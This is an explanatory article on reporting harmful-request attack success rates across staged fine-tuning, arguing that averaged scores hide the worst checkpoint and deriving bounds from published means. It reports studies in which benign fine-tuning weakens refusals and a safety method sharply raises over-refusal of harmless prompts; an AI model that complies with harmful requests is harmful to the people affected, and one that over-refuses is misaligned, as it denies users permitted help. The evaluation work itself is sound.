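# Reporting safety scores across multi-stage training without hiding the worst checkpoint

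## How safety is measured when a model is trained in stages

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages, each with its own data and objective, and save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights, after each stage. Testers can give every checkpoint the same harmful requests and count how often the model complies. This count sometimes rises or falls sharply from one stage to the next. Anyone who publishes the results has to summarize the series in a few numbers, and the choice of summary determines whether readers can identify the worst checkpoint.

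### From pretraining to a customer's own model

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, code and documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, gives the example of a base model that responds to a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

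Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a pretrained model into something like an assistant by training it to reproduce good answers to example requests. In preference training, which comes next, people or another model mark which of two responses to a prompt is better, and training shifts the model toward the preferred kind. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to those judgments and then optimizes the language model against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model. Many developers then add a round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, which strengthens whatever the model did on successful attempts.

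*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued on 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, extended the model to longer documents, and then applied SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They made two models from the same base, one that reasons at length before it answers and another that answers directly, so the checkpoints form a tree. They released the final model of every stage and the intermediate checkpoints.

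Other teams order the stages differently. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Muse Glimmer team at Meta, 2026) describes a distillation stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. In this stage, a larger model grades the smaller one's text token by token. The recipe in *Limite 1B* (2026) starts with distillation and DPO, then alternates reinforcement learning with short SFT stages. Along the way, it merges checkpoints by averaging their weights. A merged model has new weights, so a safety score for either original checkpoint doesn't establish how the merged model behaves.

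A checkpoint can be both a finished product and a starting point for further training. After releasing Olmo 3 Think 32B, its developers ran the reinforcement learning stage for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Researchers also study the early stages in their own right. *Coopshift* (2026) uses 21 public checkpoints, with one base, one SFT and one preference-trained or otherwise aligned release from each of seven model families.

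Customers can add further training stages. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) describes the usual commercial arrangement, in which a provider aligns a model, a user uploads data for a task, and the provider fine-tunes the model on that data and hosts the result. If the weights are open, as with Muse Glimmer, anyone can do the fine-tuning. Many use LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Adapting one model to several tasks in turn is called sequential fine-tuning, and it produces checkpoints well beyond the last one the original developer tested.

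### From prompts to an attack success rate

A harmful-request benchmark is a fixed list of prompts that a safe model should refuse. The tester sends each prompt to the model, records the response, and passes it to a judge, which is a classifier or another language model that labels the response as harmful or not. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts whose response the judge labels harmful:

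ASR = (responses judged harmful) / n, where n is the number of prompts.

A lower attack success rate means a safer model. Despite the name, the measure doesn't require an attack. Some benchmarks wrap their requests in jailbreaks, text designed to get around a refusal, while others use plain requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, used plain requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They dropped the copyright questions from its 320 test prompts, leaving 240, and used a 13-billion-parameter classifier built for HarmBench to label the answers.

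Studies measure attack success rate, in the broad sense, in different ways, so a 10% from one set-up is not equivalent to a 10% from another. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran 440 prompts from SORRY-Bench, ten in each of 44 risk categories, and counted a request as fulfilled when the response gave substantial help with it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote 330 prompts and had GPT-4 grade every response from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" counts only responses graded 5. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, had two language models sort answers into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text. For the LoRA models, the two agreed on whether an answer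 complied in 98.7% of cases.

The same model can get different scores on the same test. Qi and colleagues measured GPT-3.5 Turbo before any fine-tuning at 1.8%, 4.5% and 5.5% on the same 330 prompts, and they attributed the differences to the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's request. Sampling also affects the score. Most models can either pick the most likely token each time or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, and if they draw at random, repeating the test will give a slightly different count.

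There is a standard way to say how precise an ASR is. If p is the measured proportion and n the number of prompts, its standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose 24 of 240 responses are harmful. The harmful response rate, p, is then 0.10, and its standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90/240), about 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 6.2% to 13.8%. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends printing the standard error beneath every score, along with the number of questions. NIST, the US standards agency, also asks evaluators for confidence intervals or standard errors in a draft guide to automated benchmarks, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. The draft was open for comment until March 2026.

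The standard error formula treats the prompts as independent random draws from a much larger pool. It measures only the uncertainty from which prompts were drawn and from sampling one response to each, so it does not account for a biased judge or an unlucky training run. When prompts come in related groups, the formula can give too small a standard error. In one reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. The formula also breaks down when the rate of harmful responses is near zero, as it tends to be for well-aligned models. If none of 240 responses are harmful, the formula gives a standard error of exactly 0, yet a true rate of 1.2% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

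A low ASR can also be misleading, because a model that refuses everything scores 0%, and one that answers in gibberish might too. When longer fine-tuning did not raise the harmfulness rate further, Qi and colleagues suspected that the overfitted model had become worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones. Testers therefore also measure the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, usually with prompts that only look dangerous.

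Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results give a good reason to report over-refusal alongside ASR. To protect safety during sequential fine-tuning, they mixed refusals of harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones into the training data. On Mistral-7B, this lowered ASR to an average of 51.1 points below the starting model, but over-refusal on a set of hard harmless prompts rose by 53.4 points. A gentler method, which used the same examples only to keep the model's output probabilities close to the original's, lowered ASR by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. If only ASR were reported, the first method would look much better than the second.

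### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass over ordinary instruction datasets. On Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday requests and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model. The second dataset, Dolly, had a similar but smaller effect. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) concluded that customers may weaken a model's safeguards just by using the fine-tuning service as intended.

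The effect persists in newer models. Fraser and colleagues tested 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models and two datasets, and harmfulness rose in every combination. Alssum and colleagues found that attack success rate rose after training on school mathematics, sentiment classification and code. In late 2026, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless data, and harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points in 84 of 138 cases. The size of the effect depended heavily on the data. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 of its LoRA runs on the seven models of the main experiment, while mathematics and medical questions mostly did not. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where the mathematics problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points.

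Researchers disagree somewhat about the cause. Alssum and colleagues treat the loss as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes it to damage in an output-side mechanism that turns recognition of harm into refusal. Cao and colleagues' evidence favors something like the second account. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of the original models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned ones. Using the states at the end of the user's request, the classifiers still separated harmful from harmless requests in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. A model can therefore lose the refusal behavior while its internal states still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and its ASR does not show whether they do.

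### The grid of cells

Safety can change at every stage, so a single test at the end is not enough. A thorough experiment varies the stage, the ordering of the tasks and the training seed. Ordering is included because training on code and then summaries may not produce the same model as the reverse. The seed is the number that fixes random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Each measured combination of stage, ordering and seed is called a cell.

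The grid grows quickly. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned on three tasks (code, summaries of German news and science questions), which allow six orderings. With three stages and three seeds, the full grid would have 54 cells for each model and training method. They ran plain fine-tuning in all six orderings but repeated only one ordering with further seeds, which is understandable because each ordering takes three training runs. Orderings that begin with the same task can share their first checkpoint if the seed is the same, so a three-task grid has 18 cells per seed but only 15 distinct fine-tuned models.

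The order of training tasks can change which method looks better. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compares several ways of fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks. When reading comprehension came last, a baseline using random selection had an attack success rate (ASR) of 7.8%, against 15.5% for elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights. When reading comprehension came second, the baseline's ASR was 15.5% and elastic weight consolidation's was 12.8%. The random seed can also affect the result. Cao and colleagues found that in 4 of 40 pairings of model and dataset, the seed alone determined whether the fine-tuned model crossed their 10-point threshold.

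Few readers want 54 numbers, so authors summarize them. In an invented example, a team fine-tunes a model on four tasks in turn, with one ordering and one seed, and measures ASRs of 4%, 38%, 9% and 5%. The four usual summaries are as follows.

| Summary | What it takes from the grid | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint-averaged score | Mean of all four cells | 14% |
| Final-checkpoint score | The last stage only | 5% |
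| Best-checkpoint score | The lowest ASR | 4% |
| Worst-checkpoint score | The highest ASR | 38% |

All four figures correctly describe the same model's history, and the largest is more than nine times the smallest. Which one to use depends on what the reader wants to estimate.

Developers rarely choose the "best" checkpoint by its ASR. Lambert describes teams that train with several learning rates and keep whichever checkpoint does best on a held-out set of evaluations. For Olmo 3, the deciding scores were in mathematics, coding and reasoning. A team that chose this way could release any of the four checkpoints in the example, including the one with a 38% ASR.

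With more than one seed or ordering, a name in the table can refer to more than one number. Suppose the team repeats the sequence with a second seed and gets 6%, 12%, 7% and 5%. If it averages the two seeds at each stage and then takes the worst stage, it gets 25%, at stage two. If it takes the highest of the eight scores, it still gets 38%.

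## How published studies summarize safety over stages, and what their summaries leave out

Every published study of sequential fine-tuning involves choosing how to summarize safety across stages, and readers often see only the resulting number. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, which Thong Bach and three colleagues published in April 2026, reports the mean and standard deviation of the attack success rate for each training method. It doesn't report the worst measurement, but readers can calculate from those two figures how bad it must have been.

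### Twelve cells in one number

Bach and colleagues wanted to fine-tune models on a series of harmless tasks without weakening the models' refusals or mixing in safety examples, so they filtered the training data. For each example, they computed the gradient, which measures how strongly and in which direction the example would push the model's weights. They kept about a fifth of the examples, those with gradients closest to the median in size. The discarded examples with the largest gradients were often short-answer items, such as classification, where the expected answer was much shorter than what the aligned model would write.

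The team tested the filter on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. They trained each model on Dolly, then on school mathematics (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedMCQA) and reading comprehension (SQuAD v2), with three seeds. To measure attack success rate (ASR), they sent each model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and had the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 judge the responses.

The main safety table has one ASR per model and method. Each ASR combines 6,240 responses from 12 cells, one for each pairing of four checkpoints with three seeds. For Llama-3.1, the ASR is 44.2 ± 22.5% with standard fine-tuning, 23.3 ± 28.0% with O-LoRA (an earlier method that confines each task's updates to separate directions in weight space), and 18.3 ± 17.3% with the proposed filter.

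O-LoRA's standard deviation is larger than its mean. Since an ASR can't fall below zero, some of the cells must lie far above 23.3%. The other scores in the same table vary much less. On Llama-3.1, no standard deviation for truthfulness or four tests of general ability exceeds 2.6 points. Averaging over stages therefore hides much more variation in ASR than in the other scores.

### What the ± covers

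Bach and colleagues define the ± in the table's caption as a standard deviation over three seeds, but they write in the text that the large ASR spreads "reflect natural variation across the four training stages" rather than instability within one stage. The two statements don't fit together well. If the team had averaged each seed's four checkpoints and then taken the standard deviation of the three averages, differences between stages would largely have canceled out, because every average would include all four stages. The explanation in the text makes sense only if stages entered the calculation directly. Most likely the team pooled all 12 cells, in which case the ± mixes variation between stages with variation between seeds.

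If safety scores differ between seeds, retraining with the same recipe may produce a safer or less safe model, and more runs would show how often. A difference between stages means that the same checkpoint is bad in run after run, and anyone who uses that checkpoint should know.

The mixture also makes it hard to judge the filter's five-point lead over O-LoRA. If the caption describes the spread correctly, the standard error of that difference is √(28.0²/3 + 17.3²/3), about 19 points, so the lead could easily be chance. But if the spread comes mostly from differences between stages, it isn't an error bar on the mean, because the team measured all four stages rather than a sample of them. In that case the lead might be quite reproducible, but the printed figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

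### How bad the worst cell must have been

A mean and a standard deviation do put a floor under the largest value. Take k ASRs with mean m, and call the largest one M. Each ASR x lies between 0 and M, so x(M − x) is never negative, which is the same as x² ≤ Mx. Averaging this over all k values shows that the mean of the squares is at most M × m. The mean of the squares also equals m² + v, where v is the variance (the squared standard deviation) computed by dividing by k. Combining the two gives

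M ≥ m + v/m.

Researchers usually divide by k − 1 when they compute a standard deviation s, in which case v = s²(k − 1)/k. For O-LoRA with 12 cells, v is 28.0² × 11/12, or about 719, so M must be at least 23.3 + 719/23.3, or about 54.1%.

The true minimum is a little higher. The formula gives the exact minimum only if every cell is either 0 or M, and so few cells can rarely match the printed mean and standard deviation that way. For a fixed total and a fixed ceiling, the spread is widest when as many cells as possible are at the ceiling, one is in between and the rest are zero. The exact minimum is the lowest ceiling at which this arrangement reaches the printed standard deviation. With four values, O-LoRA's cells would be 56.1, 37.1, 0 and 0, which have a mean of 23.3 and a standard deviation of 28.0.

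The ± could be computed over four stage scores (each averaged over seeds), 12 separate cells, or three seed scores (each averaged over stages), so the calculation has to cover all three cases.

| Method, Llama-3.1 | Printed ASR (%) | Minimum worst value, 4 stages | 12 cells | 3 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 44.2 ± 22.5 | 55.5 | 56.2 | 57.2 |
| O-LoRA | 23.3 ± 28.0 | 56.1 | 55.0 | 54.4 |
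| Proposed filter | 18.3 ± 17.3 | 33.1 | 34.5 | 34.4 |

The choice of reading makes little difference. Under the first and third readings, the minimum applies to an average of several cells, and at least one of those cells must be at least as high as the average. Rounding in the printed figures moves the O-LoRA and filter results by less than half a point. If the team divided by k instead of k − 1, as some software does by default, every minimum goes up.

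So at least one O-LoRA checkpoint complied with roughly 54% or more of the harmful requests, about 280 of the 520, more than twice the reported average. For the proposed filter, the figure is at least 33%, or about 170 requests. On Qwen2.5, O-LoRA's 16.5 ± 19.7% likewise implies a checkpoint at 38% or higher.

O-LoRA's average is about half that of standard fine-tuning, yet the lowest possible worst values for the two are almost the same. Their worst checkpoints may not have been equally bad, since the true worst values could be much higher than these minimums. The worst value also has an upper limit, because none of k values can be more than (k − 1)/√k standard deviations above their mean, which for four values is 1.5. If the ± covers four stage scores, the worst stage was between 33.1% and 44.3% for the filter, between 56.1% and 65.3% for O-LoRA, and between 55.5% and 78.0% for standard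 fine-tuning. The filter would then beat O-LoRA on the worst stage too, while O-LoRA might be no better than standard fine-tuning. If the ± covers 12 cells, the filter's worst cell could be as high as 73.2% and O-LoRA's could be anywhere from 55% to 100%, so either method could have the worse one.

### A limit for every stage, an average in the table

Bach and colleagues aim to minimize total error on the tasks while keeping alignment drift below a tolerance δ after each task t. They say the model must stay within a safe region "throughout training, not just at convergence". They took the idea of this region, a "safety basin", from earlier work, which found that refusals held up well under small random changes to a model's weights but collapsed abruptly under larger ones. If refusals do collapse this way, a single bad step matters a lot.

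The paper's formal measure of drift, VISAGE, averages the safety margin that remains when testers nudge the weights in 100 random directions. VISAGE takes a lot of compute, and the paper reports it only for a single round of fine-tuning on Dolly, where the score for Llama-3.1 fell from 67.7 to 59.3 with the filter and to 52.8 with randomly chosen examples. For the sequence of four tasks, the evidence on refusals is the averaged ASR, which can't show whether a model stayed within a limit at every stage. O-LoRA's average on Llama-3.1 would meet a limit of 25%, but at least one of its checkpoints was above 50%.

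The paper reports task accuracy in far more detail than safety. One table gives accuracy on each task after each stage, and another has a column called "Max Drop", the largest fall in performance from one step to the next. On Qwen3-4B it is 32.5 points for standard fine-tuning and 5.6 for the filter. Bach and colleagues connect this column to safety, arguing that sudden forgetting of a task risks pushing the model out of the safety basin. They include no matching column for ASR, though they could easily have computed the largest rise from one stage to the next using responses they had already collected.

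The stated reason for averaging accuracy over checkpoints is that the average captures both how well the model learns the current task and how much it remembers of the earlier ones. That seems right to the extent that all the tasks matter throughout. It doesn't apply well to refusals, because someone who uses the second checkpoint gets that checkpoint's behavior, however safe the fourth one is.

### What the averages do support

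The results still support the paper's narrower claim that the filter lowers harmful compliance over the sequence as a whole. The filter has the lowest average ASR of any method on all three models. On Qwen2.5, it averages 10.2%, compared with 36.7% for standard fine-tuning. On Qwen3, it averages 6.0%, compared with 16.6% for standard fine-tuning, but O-LoRA is practically tied with it at 6.8%.

The filter also did better on other tests. On HarmBench, which in this paper includes jailbreaks as well as plain requests, it averaged 5.0% on Llama-3.1, compared with 10.0% for O-LoRA and 27.8% for standard fine-tuning. The HarmBench table has spreads of 1.0 to 6.7 points in brackets, with no label for what they cover. With Alpaca in place of Dolly on Qwen2.5, the filter had an ASR of 10.4%, compared with 39.8% for standard fine-tuning. The filter probably does help, since it leads in so many settings,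 even if some of the leads are small or uncertain.

The filter also had the lowest ASR in both of the alternative task orders that the team tried on Llama-3.1, but ASR levels varied widely with the order. Swapping the two middle tasks, mathematics and medicine, lowered the filter's ASR from 18.3% to 1.0% and O-LoRA's from 23.3% to 1.2%. A method that penalizes departures from the original model's output probabilities went from 43.6% to 11.0%. For most purposes, the order made more difference than the choice between the two best methods, but the headline table covers only one order.

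Judging by these results, the model was probably still safe after Dolly, the first stage in all three orders, and became much less safe later. This assumes that the figures for the alternative orders are also averages over four checkpoints, which is the paper's stated default, and that the Dolly stage was the same each time. The filter averaged 0.8% in one of the orders, so its four checkpoints there sum to 3.2%, and the Dolly checkpoint can't have been above that. In the main order, the three later checkpoints would then need to average at least 23.3% to bring the overall mean to 18.3%. The inference is uncertain because the table of task orders gives no spreads or number of seeds, and a single column of stage-by-stage scores would have made it unnecessary.

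### Reporting the last stage

Many teams score only the final model, which avoids averaging over stages but can miss changes in safety along the way. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) adapts Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct to medicine, law and code in turn, with five seeds. Its method estimates which directions in the LoRA weights carry safety behavior and keeps task updates largely out of them. It also tests the model after every domain and adds a short repair round if the refusal rate has dropped by more than 5%.

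The paper's headline tables give the safety score after the last domain, where higher is safer. For Llama-2, the paper also reports the score after every domain. With standard LoRA, it fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5 and then 43.6. With the paper's own method, it fell from 91.4 to 89.8, 87.1 and then 85.2. On average, safety fell at every step, so the final score was also the lowest, and the headline tables omitted no lower score from an earlier stage. Readers can know this only because the paper also reports the intermediate scores.

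It also lets readers check whether the method met its goal. Like Bach's team, Guo and colleagues require safety to stay close to its starting value after every domain. They present the final score, 93.2% of the original, as the method's main success. It is much better than the alternatives' scores, but it would fail the 5% tolerance they use to trigger repair rounds. The trigger uses a different measure, refusals on 200 HarmBench prompts, which may be why the repairs didn't prevent the larger drop. In an extension to five domains, the score fell to 81.6, or 89% of the original.

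The study tested all six task orders with five seeds each, which is unusually thorough. Final scores ranged from 83.9 to 85.2 with its proposed method and from 40.5 to 44.9 with standard LoRA, so order had little effect here. This contrasts sharply with the Llama-3.1 results above, but the two studies differ in so many ways (models, tasks, safety measures) that the cause is hard to guess.

But the safety score is itself an equally weighted average of refusals on HarmBench, truthful answers on TruthfulQA, and a measure of social bias. So the 6.2-point loss with the proposed method could be an 18.6-point loss in refusals alone or a mild decline in all three.

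Alssum and colleagues also average over test sets. They first trained base models to be safe, then fine-tuned them on one further task, and reported the mean ASR across AdvBench and two other collections of harmful prompts. When they fine-tuned Llama-2 on mathematics and merged the weights with MagMax, the mean ASR was 16.0%. That could mean 16% on each collection, or 48% on one and zero on the other two. The tables contain single figures with no spread over seeds. Because only one task follows the safety training, the score after the last stage is a natural choice, but the study does not show what a second or third task would do.

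*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) divides the safety training itself into three stages, using preference pairs sorted from easy to hard. The paper states that its ± is one standard deviation over three independent training runs, where the seed controls the adapter's starting weights and the order of the examples, and that each benchmark was run once per trained model. With only three runs, giving the mean and standard deviation is nearly as informative as reporting the worst run. For example, ordinary DPO on Qwen3-8B had a harmful response rate of 45.9 ± 10.3% on AdvBench, which means the worst of the three runs was between 51.8% and 57.8%.

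The study measured harmful responses only after the third stage. During training, it tracked how much more probability the model assigned to safe answers than to unsafe ones. This margin jumped at the stage boundaries, which is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many harmful requests the model would answer. A developer who discards the intermediate models may need only final scores over several seeds, but one who releases them, or lets customers fine-tune from them, would want to test them too.

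Some papers score a model before and after one round of fine-tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* does this and averages the scores over two seeds. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) makes its main comparison at a fixed point of 300 training steps, and extends selected runs to 1,000 steps to see whether the damage persists. Its captions identify the checkpoint behind each result. Choosing a fixed stopping point in advance prevents researchers from picking a flattering checkpoint afterward, but they can still miss an earlier peak in the damage, for example at step 150.

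### Choosing the checkpoint on the test set

Picking the best-scoring checkpoint creates a different problem, especially when the same test is used both to select the checkpoint and to produce the published score. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to control a simulated household robot, first by imitation and then by preference training on pairs of safe and unsafe actions. They measured how often the model finished a task without breaking a safety rule, such as wiping a dirty plate before putting food on it, so a higher score is better.

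Lee and colleagues had 110 tasks with safety risks and used 78 for training and 32 for evaluation. They used the same 32 tasks to select a checkpoint and to report the main result, with no separate development set. They disclose this and applied the same procedure to every method, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The scores themselves are still likely to be too high, because the best of several noisy scores is usually partly luck. They list one seed and, for the imitation stage, a checkpoint saved every 25 steps. That would be about a dozen checkpoints over five passes through the 475 training pairs, or fewer if several processors shared the work.

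The full method safely completed 9 of the 32 tasks (28.1%), compared with 7 for imitation alone and 1 for the untrained model. The standard error on 28.1% is about 8 percentage points, so the two extra tasks are weak evidence of an improvement over imitation.

The team also built two larger sets of altered tasks and, according to its description, did not use them to choose the checkpoint. On the 147 tasks with a distracting object added, the full method completed 35.5% safely, imitation 34.7% and the untrained model 5.1%. On the 138 tasks with a different target object, the rates were 46.9%, 43.4% and 4.8%. The improvement over the untrained model is clear. The advantage over imitation was 6.2 points on the set used for selection, but 0.8 and 3.5 points on the larger sets. The larger sets are the better guide, although some of the change may be due to the different tasks rather than to selection.

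Kumar and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting their data three ways. They used a validation set of about 10% of the data only to choose the number of stages, and reported results on data that had no role in that choice.

### Six studies side by side

The table below compares the reporting in six of these studies. Because they are only a sample, the table can't show how common each reporting practice is in the field.

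| Study | Training sequence | Safety reported for | Seeds | Orders | Can readers find the worst value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach and colleagues | Four tasks | All stages, averaged | 3, averaged | 3 on one model | For task accuracy only |
| Guo and colleagues | Three domains, five in an extension | Last stage; every stage on Llama-2 | 5 | 6, last stage only | Worst stage on Llama-2, averaged over seeds |
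| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Three tasks | Every stage | 3 for one order, otherwise 1 | 3 to 6, depending on method | Yes, for plain fine-tuning, from plotted curves |
| Alssum and colleagues | Safety training, then one task | Last stage | Single figures, no spread | 1 | No |
| Kumar and colleagues | Three stages of preference training | Last stage | 3 | 1 | Worst seed within a narrow range, no earlier stages |
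| Lee and colleagues | Imitation, then preference training | Selected checkpoint | 1 | 1 | No |

Reporting the missing numbers would have taken some teams more work than others. Bach's team had already collected every response that a worst-checkpoint column needs. Kumar's team would have had to test two more checkpoints in each staged run, and Lee's would have needed more training runs and a new set of tasks.

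## What a mean, a maximum and a tail average each estimate

Averaging over stages, as Bach's team did, gives the expected ASR for someone who receives a checkpoint at random. The final score is the risk of one model. The maximum is an upper bound on the risk of every checkpoint in the grid. To choose a summary sensibly, a team first has to decide who will use the number.

### Definitions over the grid

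Each cell in a grid of K cells has a true ASR, θ, which is the rate the team would find with an unlimited supply of similar prompts. Tests only estimate each θ, but it is easier to define the summaries for the true values first and deal with the errors afterward.

The mean gives each cell a weight w, the probability that a user meets that checkpoint:

mean = Σ wθ, with weights that add up to 1.

In a checkpoint-averaged score, every weight is 1/K. The final-checkpoint score puts all the weight on the last stage, split equally if there are several seeds. The maximum is the largest θ.

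Quantiles and tail averages both start from a chosen fraction α of the worst cells, such as the worst quarter. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain the difference for financial losses. The quantile is the smallest loss among the worst cases, so it marks the threshold of that group, while the tail average is the mean loss within the group. To calculate a tail average, sort the values and average the worst αK of them:

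tail average = (sum of the αK largest θ) / αK.

The invented four-stage example from earlier had ASRs of 4%, 38%, 9% and 5% with one seed and 6%, 12%, 7% and 5% with the other. If these are the true values, the eight cells give the following summaries.

| Summary | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Final-checkpoint score | Mean of the two last-stage cells | 5% |
| Mean | All eight cells, equal weights | 10.8% |
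| Quantile, worst quarter | Lower of the two highest cells | 12% |
| Tail average, worst quarter | Mean of the two highest cells | 25% |
| Maximum | Highest cell | 38% |

If αK isn't a whole number, the last cell counts in part. The worst 30% of eight cells is 2.4 cells, so the tail average is (38 + 12 + 0.4 × 9)/2.4, or 22.3%. The partial weight matters because a grid of a few cells always gives a distribution with jumps, and Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that some other definitions can fail to be coherent risk measures for such distributions.

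### When the mean or the final score is enough

The mean is the right number when people use several checkpoints. A company that hosts many versions of a model can weight each one by its share of traffic. If 90% of requests go to the last checkpoint of the first seed above and 10% go to that seed's second checkpoint, the expected ASR is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 38, or 8.3%. The equal-weight average for that seed is 14%, which would be the expected ASR if every checkpoint received the same traffic.

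Researchers who compare training methods have a different reason to use the mean. They want to know which method does less damage in general, and the mean uses every response they have collected. If each of 12 checkpoints has a standard error of 2.2 points and the errors are independent, the mean has a standard error of 2.2/√12, or about 0.6 points.

Equal weights are harder to justify for stages than for seeds. Someone who repeats a training recipe gets a new seed more or less at random, so an average over seeds predicts how a new run will score. But people choose which stage to release or copy, so an equal-weight average over stages is a poor guide to the score of the one they get.

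The mean can also make a rare but severe failure look small. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for AI agents that carry out tasks in many steps. If a severe failure has probability ε and cost C, and all other outcomes have almost no cost, the expected cost is about ε × C, which can be small even when C is enormous. Similarly, if 53 cells in a grid have an ASR of 2% and one has 90%, the mean is 3.6%.

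Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with severity scores in *Chain of Risk*. They graded the reasoning and final answers of 15 models on 20 safety principles, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe). A text with a 5 on one principle and a 1 on the other 19 has a mean of only 1.2, so they also recorded the highest score. The largest gap in mean severity between reasoning and answers was under 0.03 points, yet the highest scores revealed cases of clearly harmful reasoning followed by a safe-looking answer. Both this study and Pan and colleagues' show how little a mean can move when failures are concentrated, but neither measured how safety varies between training checkpoints. Li and colleagues took their maximum over principles within one text, and Pan and colleagues took their tail over an agent's possible outcomes.

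If a developer releases only the last checkpoint and deletes the others, the earlier checkpoints' ASRs don't matter to the public because nobody outside will use those checkpoints. Reporting the final score also avoids picking among noisy results, as long as the team decided in advance when training would end. With several seeds, the average final score describes the training recipe, but users of the released model need the score for the particular seed that produced it.

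### Who ends up with an intermediate checkpoint

Intermediate checkpoints reach users in several ways. A company may ship one early because a customer can't wait for training to finish. It may roll back to the previous stage, probably in a hurry, after the latest one breaks something. Another team may build a different product from the second stage. Staff may use a checkpoint internally to write training data or grade other models, months before any public release. And when a developer publishes the weights of every stage, as the Olmo 3 team did, anyone can use any of them, and the developer can't undo the release.

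The maximum is the best summary for these cases because a developer can state it without knowing where its checkpoints will end up or who will use them. Σ wθ can't exceed the largest θ, whatever the weights are. No smaller number is guaranteed to be an upper bound, since all the use might fall on the worst cell.

This guarantee covers only the checkpoints in the grid, and only unmodified copies. Someone who fine-tunes the second checkpoint gets a new model that could be worse than anything the developer measured. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, do prove a limit that extends to later fine-tuning, and it starts, oddly enough, from an average. They add random noise of size σ to every weight and average the model's score on a benchmark, scaled from 0 to 1 with higher being better. If that average is p and fine-tuning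 moves the weights by a total distance d, the new average is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and d = σ, the guaranteed score is 0.61. But d is the length of the whole move across billions of weights, while σ is the noise on a single weight, so the limit is useful only for tiny changes. For practical purposes, someone who builds on a checkpoint has to test the result.

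### Between the mean and the maximum

A maximum depends on one cell, while an ordinary mean weights all K cells equally. A tail average equals the mean when α = 1 and the maximum when α is at or below 1/K, and lies between them for other values of α.

The quantile is less useful for safety because it doesn't depend on how bad the results beyond the threshold are. If the 38% in the example were 90%, the worst-quarter quantile would still be 12%, while the tail average would rise from 25% to 51%. Acerbi and Tasche also object that the quantile for two combined risks can be larger than the sum of their separate quantiles. Suppose a team tests ten cells on equal numbers of fraud and cybercrime prompts. One model complies with half of the fraud prompts, another complies with half of the cybercrime prompts, and the models refuse all the other prompts. The worst-fifth quantile, which is the second-highest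 cell, is 0% for fraud, 0% for cybercrime and 25% for the two together, while the tail average is 25% in all three cases.

The size of the tail has to suit the size of the grid. *SHARP* (2026) compares language models mainly by their average risk on the worst 5% of prompts, which makes sense for a long list of prompts. In a sequential study with 20 cells or fewer, the average over the worst 5% of cells is simply the maximum. A tail can also be so wide that it adds nothing to the mean. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that when imperfect outcomes are rarer than the tail fraction, the tail average moves exactly with the mean. For example, if each method has an ASR above zero in only one of 12 cells, its worst-quarter average is four times its mean, so both measures rank the methods in the same order.

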